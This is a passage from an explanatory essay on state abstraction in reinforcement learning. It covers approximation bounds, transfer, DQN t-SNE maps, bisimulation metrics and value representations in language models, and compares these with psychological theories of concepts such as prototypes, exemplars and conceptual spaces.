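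The distance from L to P is 0, and it would be 0.1 if the pear were worth 9.9. N is at distance 7 from L, M at 9 and R at 10. K is the furthest from L. Going left gives 9 less reward in K than in L, and it leads to a fork with 10 in reward still to come instead of ending the run, so the distance is 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. In this version, the distance between two states is never smaller than the difference in their values, so states that are close together must have similar values. But states with similar values can be far apart, as L and K are despite having identical optimal action values. A map that puts states of similar value close together can therefore be very different from one that does so for states with similar futures.

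### The cost of merging near-equals

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, work out how much an agent can lose by merging states that are only roughly alike. In the graded version of the optimal-Q rule, two states may share a group if no action's optimal value differs between them by more than a small number ε. The agent finds the best policy for the groups and then follows it in the real environment. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, its loss from any starting state s is at most

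V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

where π is the policy it follows. The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

1. The agent replaces the action values of several states with a single estimate, and errors of up to ε can build up over later steps. Its estimates are therefore off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 0.1.
2. It may underrate the best action by 0.1 and overrate a worse one by 0.1, so a wrong choice costs at most 0.2.
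3. It may make such a mistake at every step. After discounting, the mistakes add up to at most 0.2/(1 − γ), or 2.

No policy can collect more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in such an environment, so a guaranteed loss of at most 2 is informative. But at ε = 0.05 the bound reaches 10 and no longer excludes any policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound becomes uninformative at ε = 0.005. Agents that give distant rewards more weight therefore need very accurate groups for the guarantee to be useful.

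The bound describes the worst case, and the real loss can be much smaller. If we divide the forager's rewards by 10 to fit the assumption, L and M differ by 0.9 in the value of going right, and the bound is 180, which is too large to be useful. But merging them loses no reward, because going left is best in both. In tests on several small tasks, Abel found that raising ε gave fewer groups and larger losses, at rates that varied with the task.

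Near-equality also doesn't determine which states belong together. Suppose that ε is 0.5 and that going left is worth 10, 9.6 and 9.2 at three otherwise identical forks. The middle fork can be grouped with either of the others, but all three can't share a group, because the outer two differ by 0.8. An agent can avoid this problem by rounding every action value to fixed steps of 0.5, but then it may separate two almost identical forks that fall on either side of a boundary. Representations that place states of similar value close together therefore don't divide into definite groups by themselves, and anyone who calls such groups concepts has to explain where the boundaries come from.

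### When the goal changes

People keep their concepts when their goals change. The six forks let us check how far each kind of group stays the same after such a change.

Suppose first that apples and pears both fall in value from 10 to 2, while everything else stays the same. L and P still match on every action. K's left path is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so K no longer has the same action values as L, although left is still the best choice at both. At M the forager should now go right for the fig. So the group {L, P} is still exactly right, {L, K, P} still gives the right action but no longer the right values, and {L, K, M, P} gives the wrong action at M.

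The model rule does best here because its groups determine where each action leads. They therefore keep working under any new reward that depends only on the group and the action, and the agent can recalculate each group's value without redrawing the boundaries. The optimal-Q rule does not guarantee this, because it merges states that reach the same total reward by different routes.

Now suppose that only apples stop giving reward. Both paths at L become worthless, but K's left path is still worth 10, since it leads to berries and a pear. A forager that stored only the optimal action values recorded L and K identically, so it has no record that one of them depended on apples. The model rule merged L with P because an apple and a pear gave the same reward, so this time it fails too.

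A finer rule holds up at least as well as a coarser one under such changes, because if every member of a large group still needs the same action, so does every member of any smaller group inside it. The finer rule may keep distinctions that have become useless, but it also keeps any necessary ones that the coarser rule keeps. Grouping by V alone and grouping by best action can't be ranked this way, since neither is finer than the other.

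Walsh and colleagues show that a coarse rule can still be better than a fine one when new tasks resemble old ones. Their method solves a sample of tasks, applies one of the rules to each, and finds which features of the state the resulting groups depend on. If a feature matters in any of the sampled tasks, the agent keeps it for new ones, but the agent has to learn the values again.

In their example, an agent moves around a grid and can also change a colour or a counter, at a penalty. The penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour's current value, so the optimal-Q rule keeps the colour along with the agent's two coordinates. Changing the colour is never worthwhile, so the action-and-value rule keeps only the coordinates. The action rule also drops one coordinate, and planning in a new grid then leads to a poor policy. The action-and-value rule gives the smallest set of groups that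 is still safe, but Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that its safety depends on having seen enough tasks from the same family. If apples and pears had always been worth the same, the method would have no basis for distinguishing them.

To keep that difference, the agent must record what it finds as well as what it is worth. Vereecken and colleagues group states by predictions of *outcomes*, which are features of the environment that matter for reward but don't depend on the current task. For the forager, two such predictions could be "an apple to the left" and "a pear to the left". They prove that these groups allow optimal transfer between tasks in which a plan fixed in advance does as well as one that reacts to each state. They call this transfer optimal but limited, and extend it with reusable skills. Halvagal and colleagues likewise found that, on some Atari games, algorithms transferred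 better when their representations followed the structure of the environment than when they followed shared actions.

Tindell's salt-deprived rats must have kept a similar record. An agent that groups states by their outcomes can change its goals more easily, but it is no longer grouping them by value.

### Human concepts as a kind of state abstraction

Recent work starts instead with concepts that people can read and treats them as a way of grouping states. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) study agents that first answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about the screen and then choose an action using only the answers. They call each question a concept. In the video game Pong, one question might be whether the paddle is above the middle. The part of the agent that chooses actions cannot distinguish between states with the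 same answers, so any set of concepts is also a state abstraction.

One approach is to select a small number of concepts from a larger bank written by people or language models. A concept is "decision-relevant" if an agent without it would confuse states that need different actions. In the simplest example, four places numbered 1 to 4 form a loop. Places 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, and the others give nothing. The agent can move either way or stay. If its only concept is "even", it can stay at the odd places and leave the even ones, for an average total reward of 9.5. If its only concept is "divisible by three", it can't tell place 1 from places 2 and 4, so it leaves place 1 when it should stay, and its average total falls to 9.1.

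Raman and colleagues compare sets of concepts by the largest gap in action value between two states that have the same answer for every concept in the set. This gap serves as ε in the 2016 bound, so the loss is again at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². They prove that an idealised version of their selection method finds the set of a given size with the smallest gap. Even if the estimated action values are off by up to δ, the gap for the chosen set is at most 4δ larger than the smallest possible.

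These guarantees assume that the agent answers its questions correctly. If an adversary can change the answer to each question in just one state, it can make the agent confuse the two states that differ most, whichever concepts the agent uses. Raman and colleagues also prove that well-chosen concepts remain better when a person corrects some of the agent's answers, but their proof assumes that the ranking of concept sets stays the same as the answers become more accurate.

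They tested the method without a condition used in their proof, that it separate pairs of states strictly in order of their difference in value, because this condition made performance worse. The loss bound still applies, since it holds for any set of concepts, but the proof that the method picks the best set does not. With correct answers, the method beat three simpler selection methods in four of five tasks, by 159 per cent in a pole-balancing task and by 5 per cent in the game Boxing. It did poorly in Pong, but did well there when the agent had to work out the answers from the screen.

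The guarantees would be the same if nobody could understand the questions, because the mathematics uses only how the questions divide the states. The concepts are human because of the bank they come from. Their one advantage over bare groups is that the same questions can describe many different situations. In Pong, which had 228 candidate concepts, the agent met 1,951 different combinations of answers in 200,000 steps.

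The choice of concepts also depends on the reward. Suppose the forager can keep only one question, either "is there food on the left?" or "is there an apple here?" With the original rewards, the question about the left is better because the largest gap within its groups is 9, compared with 10 for the question about apples. If apples no longer give a reward, the gap for the left question rises to 10 and the gap for the apple question falls to 9, so the apple question becomes better. A forager that had kept only the left question could not work out the apple question from its groups or their values, so someone would have to offer it the bank of questions again.

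## What the internal maps of deep agents show

Researchers have looked inside trained DQNs to see whether they place screens of similar value close together, which their training does not require.

### Two hours of Space Invaders

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, made the map that Sotala cites. They let a trained DQN play two hours of Space Invaders, in which the player moves a gun along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind orange bunkers and shoots at rows of invaders. For each screen, they recorded the activity of the 512 units in the network's last hidden layer. They used t-SNE to turn these recordings into a flat map with one point per screen, and coloured each point by the value the network predicted, from dark blue (lowest) to dark red (highest).

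As Mnih and colleagues expected, screens that look alike tended to lie close together. They also found "instances" of neighbouring screens that look different but have similar expected reward. In their examples, the screens come from near the end of a level, when the bunkers no longer matter much. This is weaker than Sotala's version, in which screens of similar value generally lie close together. They give no figure for how common the instances were.

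The map also suggests that screens with similar predicted values don't always appear close together. The network predicts high values for both a full screen of invaders and a nearly cleared one, because clearing the screen brings on a new set of invaders. Half-cleared screens have lower values. But the examples of full screens are at the top right of the figure, and the nearly cleared ones are at the bottom left.

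Mnih and colleagues added screens from 30 minutes of human play to check whether the map depended on how the agent played. The human's screens formed a similar structure, and many of their clusters overlapped with the agent's.

A map like this makes it hard to tell what training has contributed. Most screens in a recording closely resemble the ones just before and after them and have nearly the same value. Even a network with random weights would tend to place such screens together, because similar inputs usually produce similar activity.

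### How t-SNE makes a flat map

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. For each screen i, it gives every other screen j a score that falls quickly with the distance d between their lists of activity:

p(j | i) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", since the method scales the scores to add up to 1. It chooses the width σᵢ separately for each screen so that every screen has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then scatters the points on a plane and scores each pair there by a curve that falls more slowly with the map distance m:

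q(i, j) ∝ 1 / (1 + m²)

Finally, it gradually moves the points until the two sets of scores match as closely as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The difference between the two curves exaggerates gaps. If we set σ to 1 and ignore the scaling, a distance of 0.5 in the layer has the same score as a distance of about 0.36 on the map, and a distance of 3 in the layer has the same score as about 9.4 on the map. A gap six times as wide in the layer is therefore about 26 times as wide on the map, so white space between two clusters is poor evidence of a sharp boundary in the network. The size of a cluster is also unreliable, because the adjustable widths make tightly packed and loosely scattered groups look alike. The map must also separate some neighbours, because 513 points can all be equally far apart in 512 dimensions, but only three can on a plane.

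### What the clusters contained

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made similar maps for the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded 120,000 screens, each with 512 numbers from the last hidden layer. They reduced the 512 numbers to 50 by keeping the directions in which the activity varied most, then applied t-SNE. They coloured the maps by value and by features extracted from the screens, such as the ball's position or the oxygen left.

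In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind the bricks and destroys many of them without returning to the paddle. Three of the clusters contained screens from before the tunnel was finished, and differed in the position and direction of the ball. Another four contained screens from afterwards, with one exception, and most of these differed by whether the ball was above or below the bricks. The exception came from a bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these screens high values, as it did the other tunnel screens.

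Pacman's clusters differed in value and in the number of bricks left to eat, and the screens within each cluster shared a pattern of bricks and a player location. Such screens look alike anyway, so it is difficult to attribute the clusters to value.

Seaquest is more informative. The player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface for air. The clusters differed mainly in oxygen level and in whether the submarine had picked up a diver. Having a diver did not raise the predicted value, so the network separated screens with and without a diver for some other reason. Zahavy and colleagues mention a likely one: surfacing with a diver refills the oxygen, while surfacing without one loses a life. The same action can therefore have very different consequences on two screens with the same predicted value. Zahavy and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the agent did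 not understand the purpose of collecting divers, because it sometimes shot at them as if they were enemies.

They identified these clusters by eye. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) concede in a companion paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, that the earlier claim to have found skills in such maps had no quantitative support. They replaced the manual inspection with an automatic method that sorts screens into 15 to 25 clusters. Because this method describes each screen only by its two map coordinates and its predicted value, it would tend to group screens of similar value even if the network did not. Zahavy and colleagues compared the chosen clusters with 10,000 random ones and none scored better, but this shows only that the clusters are not arbitrary.

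### What the last layer guarantees

Part of the match between closeness and value follows from the design of the network. DQN calculates each action value as a weighted sum of the activity in its last hidden layer. If h(s) is the list of activity for screen s, w_a is the list of weights for action a, and b_a is a constant, then

Q(s, a) = w_a · h(s) + b_a

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For a second screen t, the constant is the same, so it disappears when we subtract:

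Q(s, a) − Q(t, a) = w_a · (h(s) − h(t))

The size of such a product is never greater than the lengths of the two lists multiplied together (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). This gives

|Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)| ≤ ‖w_a‖ × ‖h(s) − h(t)‖

Two screens that produce similar activity in the network must have similar action values, unless the weights are very large. The same is true of V, the largest action value, and the weight vector with the largest norm limits how much V can differ between the two screens.

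For example, suppose the layer has only two units, with weights 3 and 4 for some action and no constant. The weight vector has length 5. A screen with activity (2, 1) has an action value of 10, so any screen within a distance of 0.1 has a value between 9.5 and 10.5. But a screen with activity (0, 2.5), which is 2.5 away, also has a value of 10, so the action value doesn't distinguish the two screens.

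DQN has many more such differences, because its last hidden layer has 512 units and it has at most 18 actions. The layer's activations can change in at least 494 independent directions without changing any action value, as long as the change doesn't require a unit to go below zero, which the network's design doesn't allow.

The inequality holds for any weights, including random ones. The colours on the Space Invaders map show predicted values, so neighbouring points would have similar colours even in an untrained network, as long as t-SNE preserved which points were neighbours. The different-looking screens that ended up close together are better evidence of learning, because the network could have produced the same outputs without representing those screens similarly.

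### Measuring distances directly

Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, object that t-SNE plots don't summarise a representation in numbers, so researchers must compare pictures using their knowledge of the game. They instead measured distances in the hidden layer. Their agent, a small DQN, moved around a three-by-three grid by turning or stepping forward, and got a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. Its input also included an irrelevant number that took one of five values at random.

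For every pair of inputs, they compared the distance in the layer with three quantities: the difference in immediate reward, the largest difference in optimal action value, and the bisimulation distance, which is zero only for states with equivalent rewards and futures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the distances in the layer tracked that quantity perfectly.

At first, the layer of a 50-unit network separated states that gave an immediate reward from all the others. Its training targets came from an older copy of the network, and once that copy had been updated, the layer also separated states two steps from the reward. Meanwhile, the distances between states in the layer grew more similar to bisimulation distances. Later in training, this similarity fell and the distances followed action values instead. Their correlation with differences in optimal action value rose to nearly 1 as the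 agent settled on the best policy.

This is much better evidence than the Space Invaders map that a network organises states by value, though the value is Q rather than V. It also shows that the network can lose useful distinctions as it improves. Two states with the same action values but different futures, like the earlier forks L and K, would end up close together.

Among layers large enough to learn the task, larger ones tended to end training less closely organised by action value, though the correlation with size was only about −0.2. Albers and colleagues explain that a small layer has to arrange its states by action value to get the outputs right, while a large one can arrange them in other ways. We would also expect this trend from the inequality, because a larger layer has more directions that don't affect the output.

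They also tried an *auxiliary loss*, an extra term in the training error that trains the network to do something besides predict the score. Theirs pushed distances in the layer towards bisimulation distances. In one network with ten units, it raised the final correlation with bisimulation from 0.11 to 0.98. Networks trained this way usually did better when the irrelevant number was somewhat outside its old range, but worse when it was very far outside.

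In a second test, Albers and colleagues changed how the agent's actions worked, froze the hidden layer and retrained only the output. The network learned the new action values more accurately when its hidden layer was organised less by the old ones. The auxiliary loss helped all but the smallest networks. So the distinctions that value training had discarded were useful once the environment changed. But the loss requires the exact bisimulation distance between every pair of states, which is impractical to compute in a large environment.

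A network can also get the right values in training by relying on the wrong feature. For example, if a hospital robot always takes the same route, it can ignore the doors and tell where it is from the number of steps it has taken. The step count no longer works when the robot starts from another room. This kind of accidental link between features, created by the agent's own behaviour, is called *policy confounding*. *Breaking Habits* (2025) compares agents trained on Q with agents trained on the *advantage*, which is Q minus V, or how much better an action is than the agent's usual choice in that state. In modified environments, the agents trained on the advantage did well, while those trained on Q did poorly. Both groups adjusted their policies directly, so the result may not apply to DQN.

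### Value or action

Reinforcement learning need not organise a network by value. Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks with the same hidden layers to find their way through a maze of six left-or-right choices. One learned by DQN and the other by PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and estimates value mainly to guide those adjustments. They measured how similar each network's activity was for pairs of places in the maze, before and after training.

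DQN formed highly similar representations of places that were equivalent under a homomorphism, meaning that they posed the same problem once the actions were renamed, but not of places with the same best action. PPO showed the reverse pattern, although both networks solved the maze. PPO's value estimates were also less accurate than DQN's.

The two methods also collect their experience differently. DQN learns from a store of past play, while PPO learns from what its current policy does. To separate the effect of the data source from that of the training objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns action values as DQN does, but from its current play. On a smaller maze, its representations resembled DQN's, so the training objective seems to matter more than the source of the data. The difference between DQN and PPO appeared before performance had peaked,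 so it was not just an effect of having mastered the maze.

In this maze, however, places that are equivalent under the homomorphism also have equal values, so the experiment can't show whether DQN had learned the equivalence or the values. The same problem affects the tests on Pong and pole balancing, which compared mirror-image states. Only DQN represented mirror images as more alike than other pairs, and in Pong the effect was weak.

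An agent whose layers are organised by action may still make sophisticated value predictions. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus small rewards or penalties when its health changes. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues changed one feature of a recorded state at a time, for example by adding a diamond, and checked how the predicted value changed.

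In 95.61 per cent of the states tested, the prediction was higher with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe than with only one or neither. The researchers excluded states in which the agent had the materials to make a pickaxe on the spot. They also swapped the inventories of early and late states. In 89.1 per cent of pairs, both states had a lower prediction with the late inventory than with the early one. The researchers infer that the agent, which has no memory, uses its possessions to judge how many achievements remain.

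These findings make it unlikely that the network just adds a fixed bonus for each useful item. Such a network would pass the diamond test only if a pickaxe raised the prediction on its own, but a fuller inventory generally lowers it. Any edit that changes the predicted value must also change the activity in the layer from which the network calculates that value, so training on reward can preserve a distinction as specific as whether a diamond is within reach. However, the agent had an easier start than DQN because its input already listed the objects around it, so it did not have to find them in an image.

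### Value inside language models

DQN starts with random weights, so whatever its layers have learned about Space Invaders comes from training on the score. A large language model, by contrast, has learned a great deal before it receives any reward, because its developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. They then use reinforcement learning, for example to reward correct answers to maths problems. In this stage, the state is the text so far, each new word or fragment is an action, and the value of a state is the expected reward for the finished answer.

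Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something like value in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. In the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, they compared the model's activity before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied it, subtracting the average before from the average after. The difference is a direction in a layer's activity, which they call the value axis.

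The axis was also informative outside the game. When the model worked on competition maths problems, its activity was lower on the axis in attempts where it changed course, and it dropped just before words like "Wait". When Jiang and colleagues pushed the activity up along the axis, the model changed course less often and was more likely to say that its answer was correct. Pushing it down had the opposite effects.

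They also measured ordinary requests to chatbots. Extracting a figure from a financial text and scoring a product review were both near the top of the axis, while a question about whether Taiwan is part of China was near the bottom. This resembles the dissimilar Space Invaders screens that had similar values. But two requests with similar positions on one axis can still be far apart in the layer, which has thousands of other directions in which finance and product reviews can differ.

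Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that value information can be concentrated in very few units. They trained a probe, a small network that reads a chosen property from a model's activity, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1 per cent of the units in a layer. In one 7-billion-parameter model, they set the most important 1 per cent of units in a single early layer to zero. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent, while recall of facts hardly changed. Zeroing the same number of random units did no harm.

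Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. The chosen units may have unusually large activity, in which case removing them would be disruptive whatever they encode. Even if they do encode value, a probe that needs only a few units shows that value is easy to read from the layer, not that the whole layer is arranged by value.

There is also a reason to doubt that a model needs to represent value to choose well. Xu and colleagues motivate their search with an idealised policy π for which

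log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where τ controls how random the choices are. They suggest that a capable policy may therefore contain information about value. But the formula involves only the difference between Q and V. If we add 5 to every action value in a state, V also rises by 5 and the policy stays the same. A model could thus know which word to write next without having any estimate of how well the whole answer will turn out.

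### What reward adds to a trained language model

Jiang and colleagues did not establish whether the value axis came from predicting text or from later training. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tested this for a similar direction in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They used reinforcement learning to train several language models in a maze designed to have no positive or negative associations. They extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished ones, and the two were almost exactly opposite. Pushing a model's activity in the punished direction made it describe itself more negatively, refuse more requests and express more uncertainty, even on tasks unrelated to the maze.

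The same effects appeared in models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses an existing representation of how well things are going rather than creating one. The effects also largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so reward is not necessary for connecting a new task to this direction.

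Later training can still change which things a model represents as promising. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer a particular word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word was highest on the value axis in 21 per cent of tests before training, close to chance, and in 36.2 per cent afterwards. Jiang and colleagues then told some of these models to use the preferred word when naming parts of a program. The models wrote fewer explanatory comments, which also happened when the researchers directly raised the models' activity along the axis.

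Studies of the weights also suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's earlier structure in place. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or closely related preference training. Depending on the model, 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. The figure was 86 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of weights unchanged.

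These figures overstate how selective the training is. The models store each weight with only two or three significant digits, so a weight of 1 plus a change of 0.001 rounds back to 1. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) attributes the apparent sparsity to this rounding, which hides many tiny updates. The paper still supports the broader point that reinforcement learning disturbs the model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Each layer's weights amplify some patterns of activity much more than others. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers largely preserved this structure and avoided changing the most strongly amplified patterns, while supervised fine-tuning changed them.

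These comparisons make it unlikely that a language model got most of its categories from reward. A model that can distinguish finance from product reviews learned to do so largely from text, and would keep the distinction even if it predicted equal success at both. The comparisons don't show that representations stay the same, because small changes to weights can have large effects on behaviour.

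The way a task is described can change how a language model groups the task's states. Halvagal and colleagues gave text descriptions of their maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that they had not trained on the maze. In every format they tried, the model represented places with the same best action as similar. When they drew the maze as a tree of text characters, the model also represented equivalent places as more alike than other places at the same depth. This extra similarity disappeared when they listed the maze's connections instead, although the places and their values were the same.

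## Concepts as stored knowledge for sorting things

Philosophers and psychologists often want different things from a theory of concepts. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), the philosopher of science Edouard Machery explains that philosophers ask what allows people to have beliefs and desires about triangles at all, while psychologists ask what knowledge about triangles people store and use to sort shapes and reason about them.

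The Space Invaders DQN can assign a value to a screen it has never seen, so it clearly stores something useful for sorting. We can compare this stored knowledge with each of the main psychological accounts. Our test case is the set of all screens for which the network predicts a value of about 8, say between 7.5 and 8.5.

### Definitions

On the classical account, a concept is a definition that gives conditions for belonging to a category, each necessary and together sufficient. An even number, for instance, is a whole number that divides by two without a remainder. Having a concept means knowing its definition, and people sort things by checking whether they meet it. The best evidence for this account comes from mathematics, where people do know and use definitions. Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, regards such concepts as exceptions and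 thinks it was a mistake to model other concepts on them.

Khalidi gives five reasons why the account has lost most of its support:

- Few everyday concepts have a definition without exceptions.
- Definitions change as inquiry advances, while the concepts seem to persist.
- A schoolchild can have the concept of a circle without knowing that all its points are equally far from the centre.
- Some experiments indicate that people who use a concept don't generally call to mind the concepts in its definition.
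- A definition consists of further concepts, which need definitions of their own. This regress could end in simple perceptions, but attempts to build all concepts out of perceptions have largely failed.

DQN avoids some of these problems. The test group has an exact definition, since a screen belongs to it if and only if its highest action value is between 7.5 and 8.5. The regress also ends in something like perception, because the network calculates action values from the brightness of pixels.

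But we chose the limits of 7.5 and 8.5, and the network doesn't use them. To choose a move, it only compares the values of different actions on the same screen. If it applies any definition, it is one like "screens on which firing has the highest value". That condition has sharp limits, and the agent acts on it. By classical standards, then, DQN's best candidates for categories group screens by action rather than by value.

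### Prototypes

Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s persuaded many psychologists to replace definitions with prototypes. A prototype is a set of features, each weighted by its importance. For apples, the features might include being round, sweet and edible. A thing counts as an apple if the weights of its features add up to a high enough score, and a higher score makes it a more typical apple.

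Rosch's Californian students rated oranges as more typical fruits than pineapples, and pineapples as more typical than coconuts. People had 90 seconds to list each fruit's features, and the lists for typical fruits had more in common with those for other fruits. People were also quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a coconut is.

These findings don't prove that people store prototypes. In another experiment that Khalidi describes, people ranked some odd numbers as "more odd" than others, although they agreed that a number is either odd or not. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* also explores the idea that people judge how typical something is by adding up its similarity to all the instances they remember, which requires no prototype.

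The weighted sum in the last step of DQN's calculation resembles a prototype model, except that a higher total means a screen is more valuable, not more typical. For example, a screen with a value of 12 scores higher than one with a value of 8, even though it is a worse example of a screen "worth about 8".

We could instead look for a prototype by averaging the features of the group's members. Suppose half the screens in some high-value group have all their invaders left and the other half have 10 per cent left. The average is 55 per cent, so the prototype would be a roughly half-cleared screen. The network gives such screens lower values, so the prototype could fall outside the group.

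The group might have two prototypes, a full screen and a nearly empty one. Each could be the centre of a category in Rosch's sense, because the screens around it look alike. The prototypes would explain these two smaller categories, but not why both belong to the same group.

Researchers could adapt Rosch's method to find out how common this is. They would describe each screen by features such as the number of invaders, the state of the bunkers and the position of the gun. If screens of equal value share no more features than other screens, the category "worth about 8" has no prototype. Reaction times would not help, because the network does the same number of calculations for every screen.

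### Exemplars

On the exemplar account, people don't need a summary of a category. They remember particular instances, or *exemplars*, and compare new things with them. Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, sets out a formula for this comparison. Each exemplar is a point in a space with a few dimensions. The distance between items i and j is

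d(i, j) = ( Σ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|ʳ )^(1/r)

where xᵢₘ is the position of item i on dimension m, and wₘ is the share of attention that the person gives to that dimension. The shares add up to 1. If r is 1, the differences on the various dimensions simply add up. Similarity falls as distance grows:

s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j)ᵖ)

Here c measures how finely the person tells items apart, and p sets the shape of the curve. If the person has no bias towards either answer, the probability of putting item i in category A instead of category B is

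P(A | i) = Σ_A s(i, j) / [ Σ_A s(i, j) + Σ_B s(i, j) ]

where each sum runs over the remembered members of that category.

For example, a player might remember two promising screens and two unpromising ones, and then see a new screen. The screens differ in how many rows of invaders are left and in how close the nearest shot is to the gun. For simplicity, r, c and p are all 1.

| Remembered screen | Difference from new screen in rows | Difference in closeness of shot | Similarity with equal attention | Similarity with 90% of attention on the shot |
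|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising, first | 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Promising, second | 3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Unpromising, first | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Unpromising, second | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With equal attention, the promising screens contribute 0.59 of a total similarity of 1.57, so the player has a 38 per cent probability of calling the new screen promising. If the player attends mainly to the shot, the probability rises to 67 per cent, although neither the screens nor the memories have changed.

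Nosofsky tested the model with 16 semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. One group of students tried to identify each semicircle after seeing it for 150 milliseconds. Nosofsky used their mistakes to infer which semicircles looked alike to them and to place all 16 in a two-dimensional space. The model then accurately predicted how other students sorted the same semicircles in four tasks, as long as attention could differ between tasks.

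This is impressive because the measure of similarity came from people who had not learned the categories. But Nosofsky analysed only the students who did relatively well (41 out of 83 in one task), and estimated attention, sensitivity and bias from the sorting results themselves. More broadly, the evidence for exemplars depends on the task. In a reply to Machery, Couchman and colleagues note that exemplar theorists often use a few items and show each one many times, so people naturally memorise them, while prototype theorists use large sets that are hard to memorise.

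Exemplar theory could account for a category like "worth about 8" much better than prototype theory can. In one of Nosofsky's tasks, small semicircles with high angles belonged with large semicircles with low angles. The average member of either category was roughly medium in size and angle, so a single prototype would have been little help. Students could still learn the categories, though they got three times as much unhurried practice as in the tasks that depended on size or angle alone, and the pass mark was 60 per cent instead of 80. In an exemplar model, a new item only has to be close to some of the members, so the category can be scattered.

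DQN, however, is not an exemplar system, because it doesn't consult its store of past experience when it plays. We could erase the store after training and the agent would play just as well. An agent that valued each new screen by looking up what had happened after similar ones would fit the exemplar account far better.

### Conceptual spaces

Nosofsky's space describes how alike things look to people. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors goes further and identifies concepts with regions of such a space. According to *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the dimensions are qualities that matter to the thinker, such as hue, pitch or temperature, and related dimensions form a *domain*, such as colour or taste. A property like RED is a convex region in a single domain. A concept like APPLE has one region in each of several domains, plus weights for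 how important each domain is and information about how the regions are correlated.

A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region for red is convex, for example, every shade between two red shades is also red. According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Gärdenfors supports the requirement that concepts be convex with experiments on how people divide up colours and with the fact that convex regions are easy to learn. Categories are also convex if people assign each thing to the nearest prototype.

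The main difficulty is where the dimensions come from. Researchers often derive them from people's ratings of how similar things are. A network's hidden layer may have hundreds of dimensions, none of which has to match a quality a person would recognise.

Convexity is easier to test. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) took two inputs that a network put in the same class and drew a line between their representations in a given layer. They fed ten evenly spaced points on the line through the rest of the network and counted how many the network put in that class. A second version of the test replaced the line with the shortest path through neighbouring data points, in case the data lie on a curved surface. They found approximate convexity in networks for images, sound, text, human movement and medical images, and training on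 the class labels generally increased it.

Researchers could run the same test on the Space Invaders agent, using bands of predicted value as the classes. Part of the result for the last hidden layer can be worked out in advance, because each action value is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant. At the midpoint between two screens' activations, each action value is therefore the average of its values on the two screens. If both screens are in the same band and have the same best action, that action is also best at the midpoint, and its value there stays in the band.

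If the screens need different actions, the midpoint may fall out of the band. Suppose a network of this kind has learned the forager's mirror-image forks L and R, where the correct turn is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. At the midpoint, each action is worth 5, so the value drops from 10 to 5. In general, the midpoint between two states worth 10 is also worth 10 only if some action is worth 10 in both. The drop is smaller when the wrong action is worth almost as much as the right one. For example, the hospital robot's lobby and kitchen are both worth 5, and the midpoint between them is worth 4.75.

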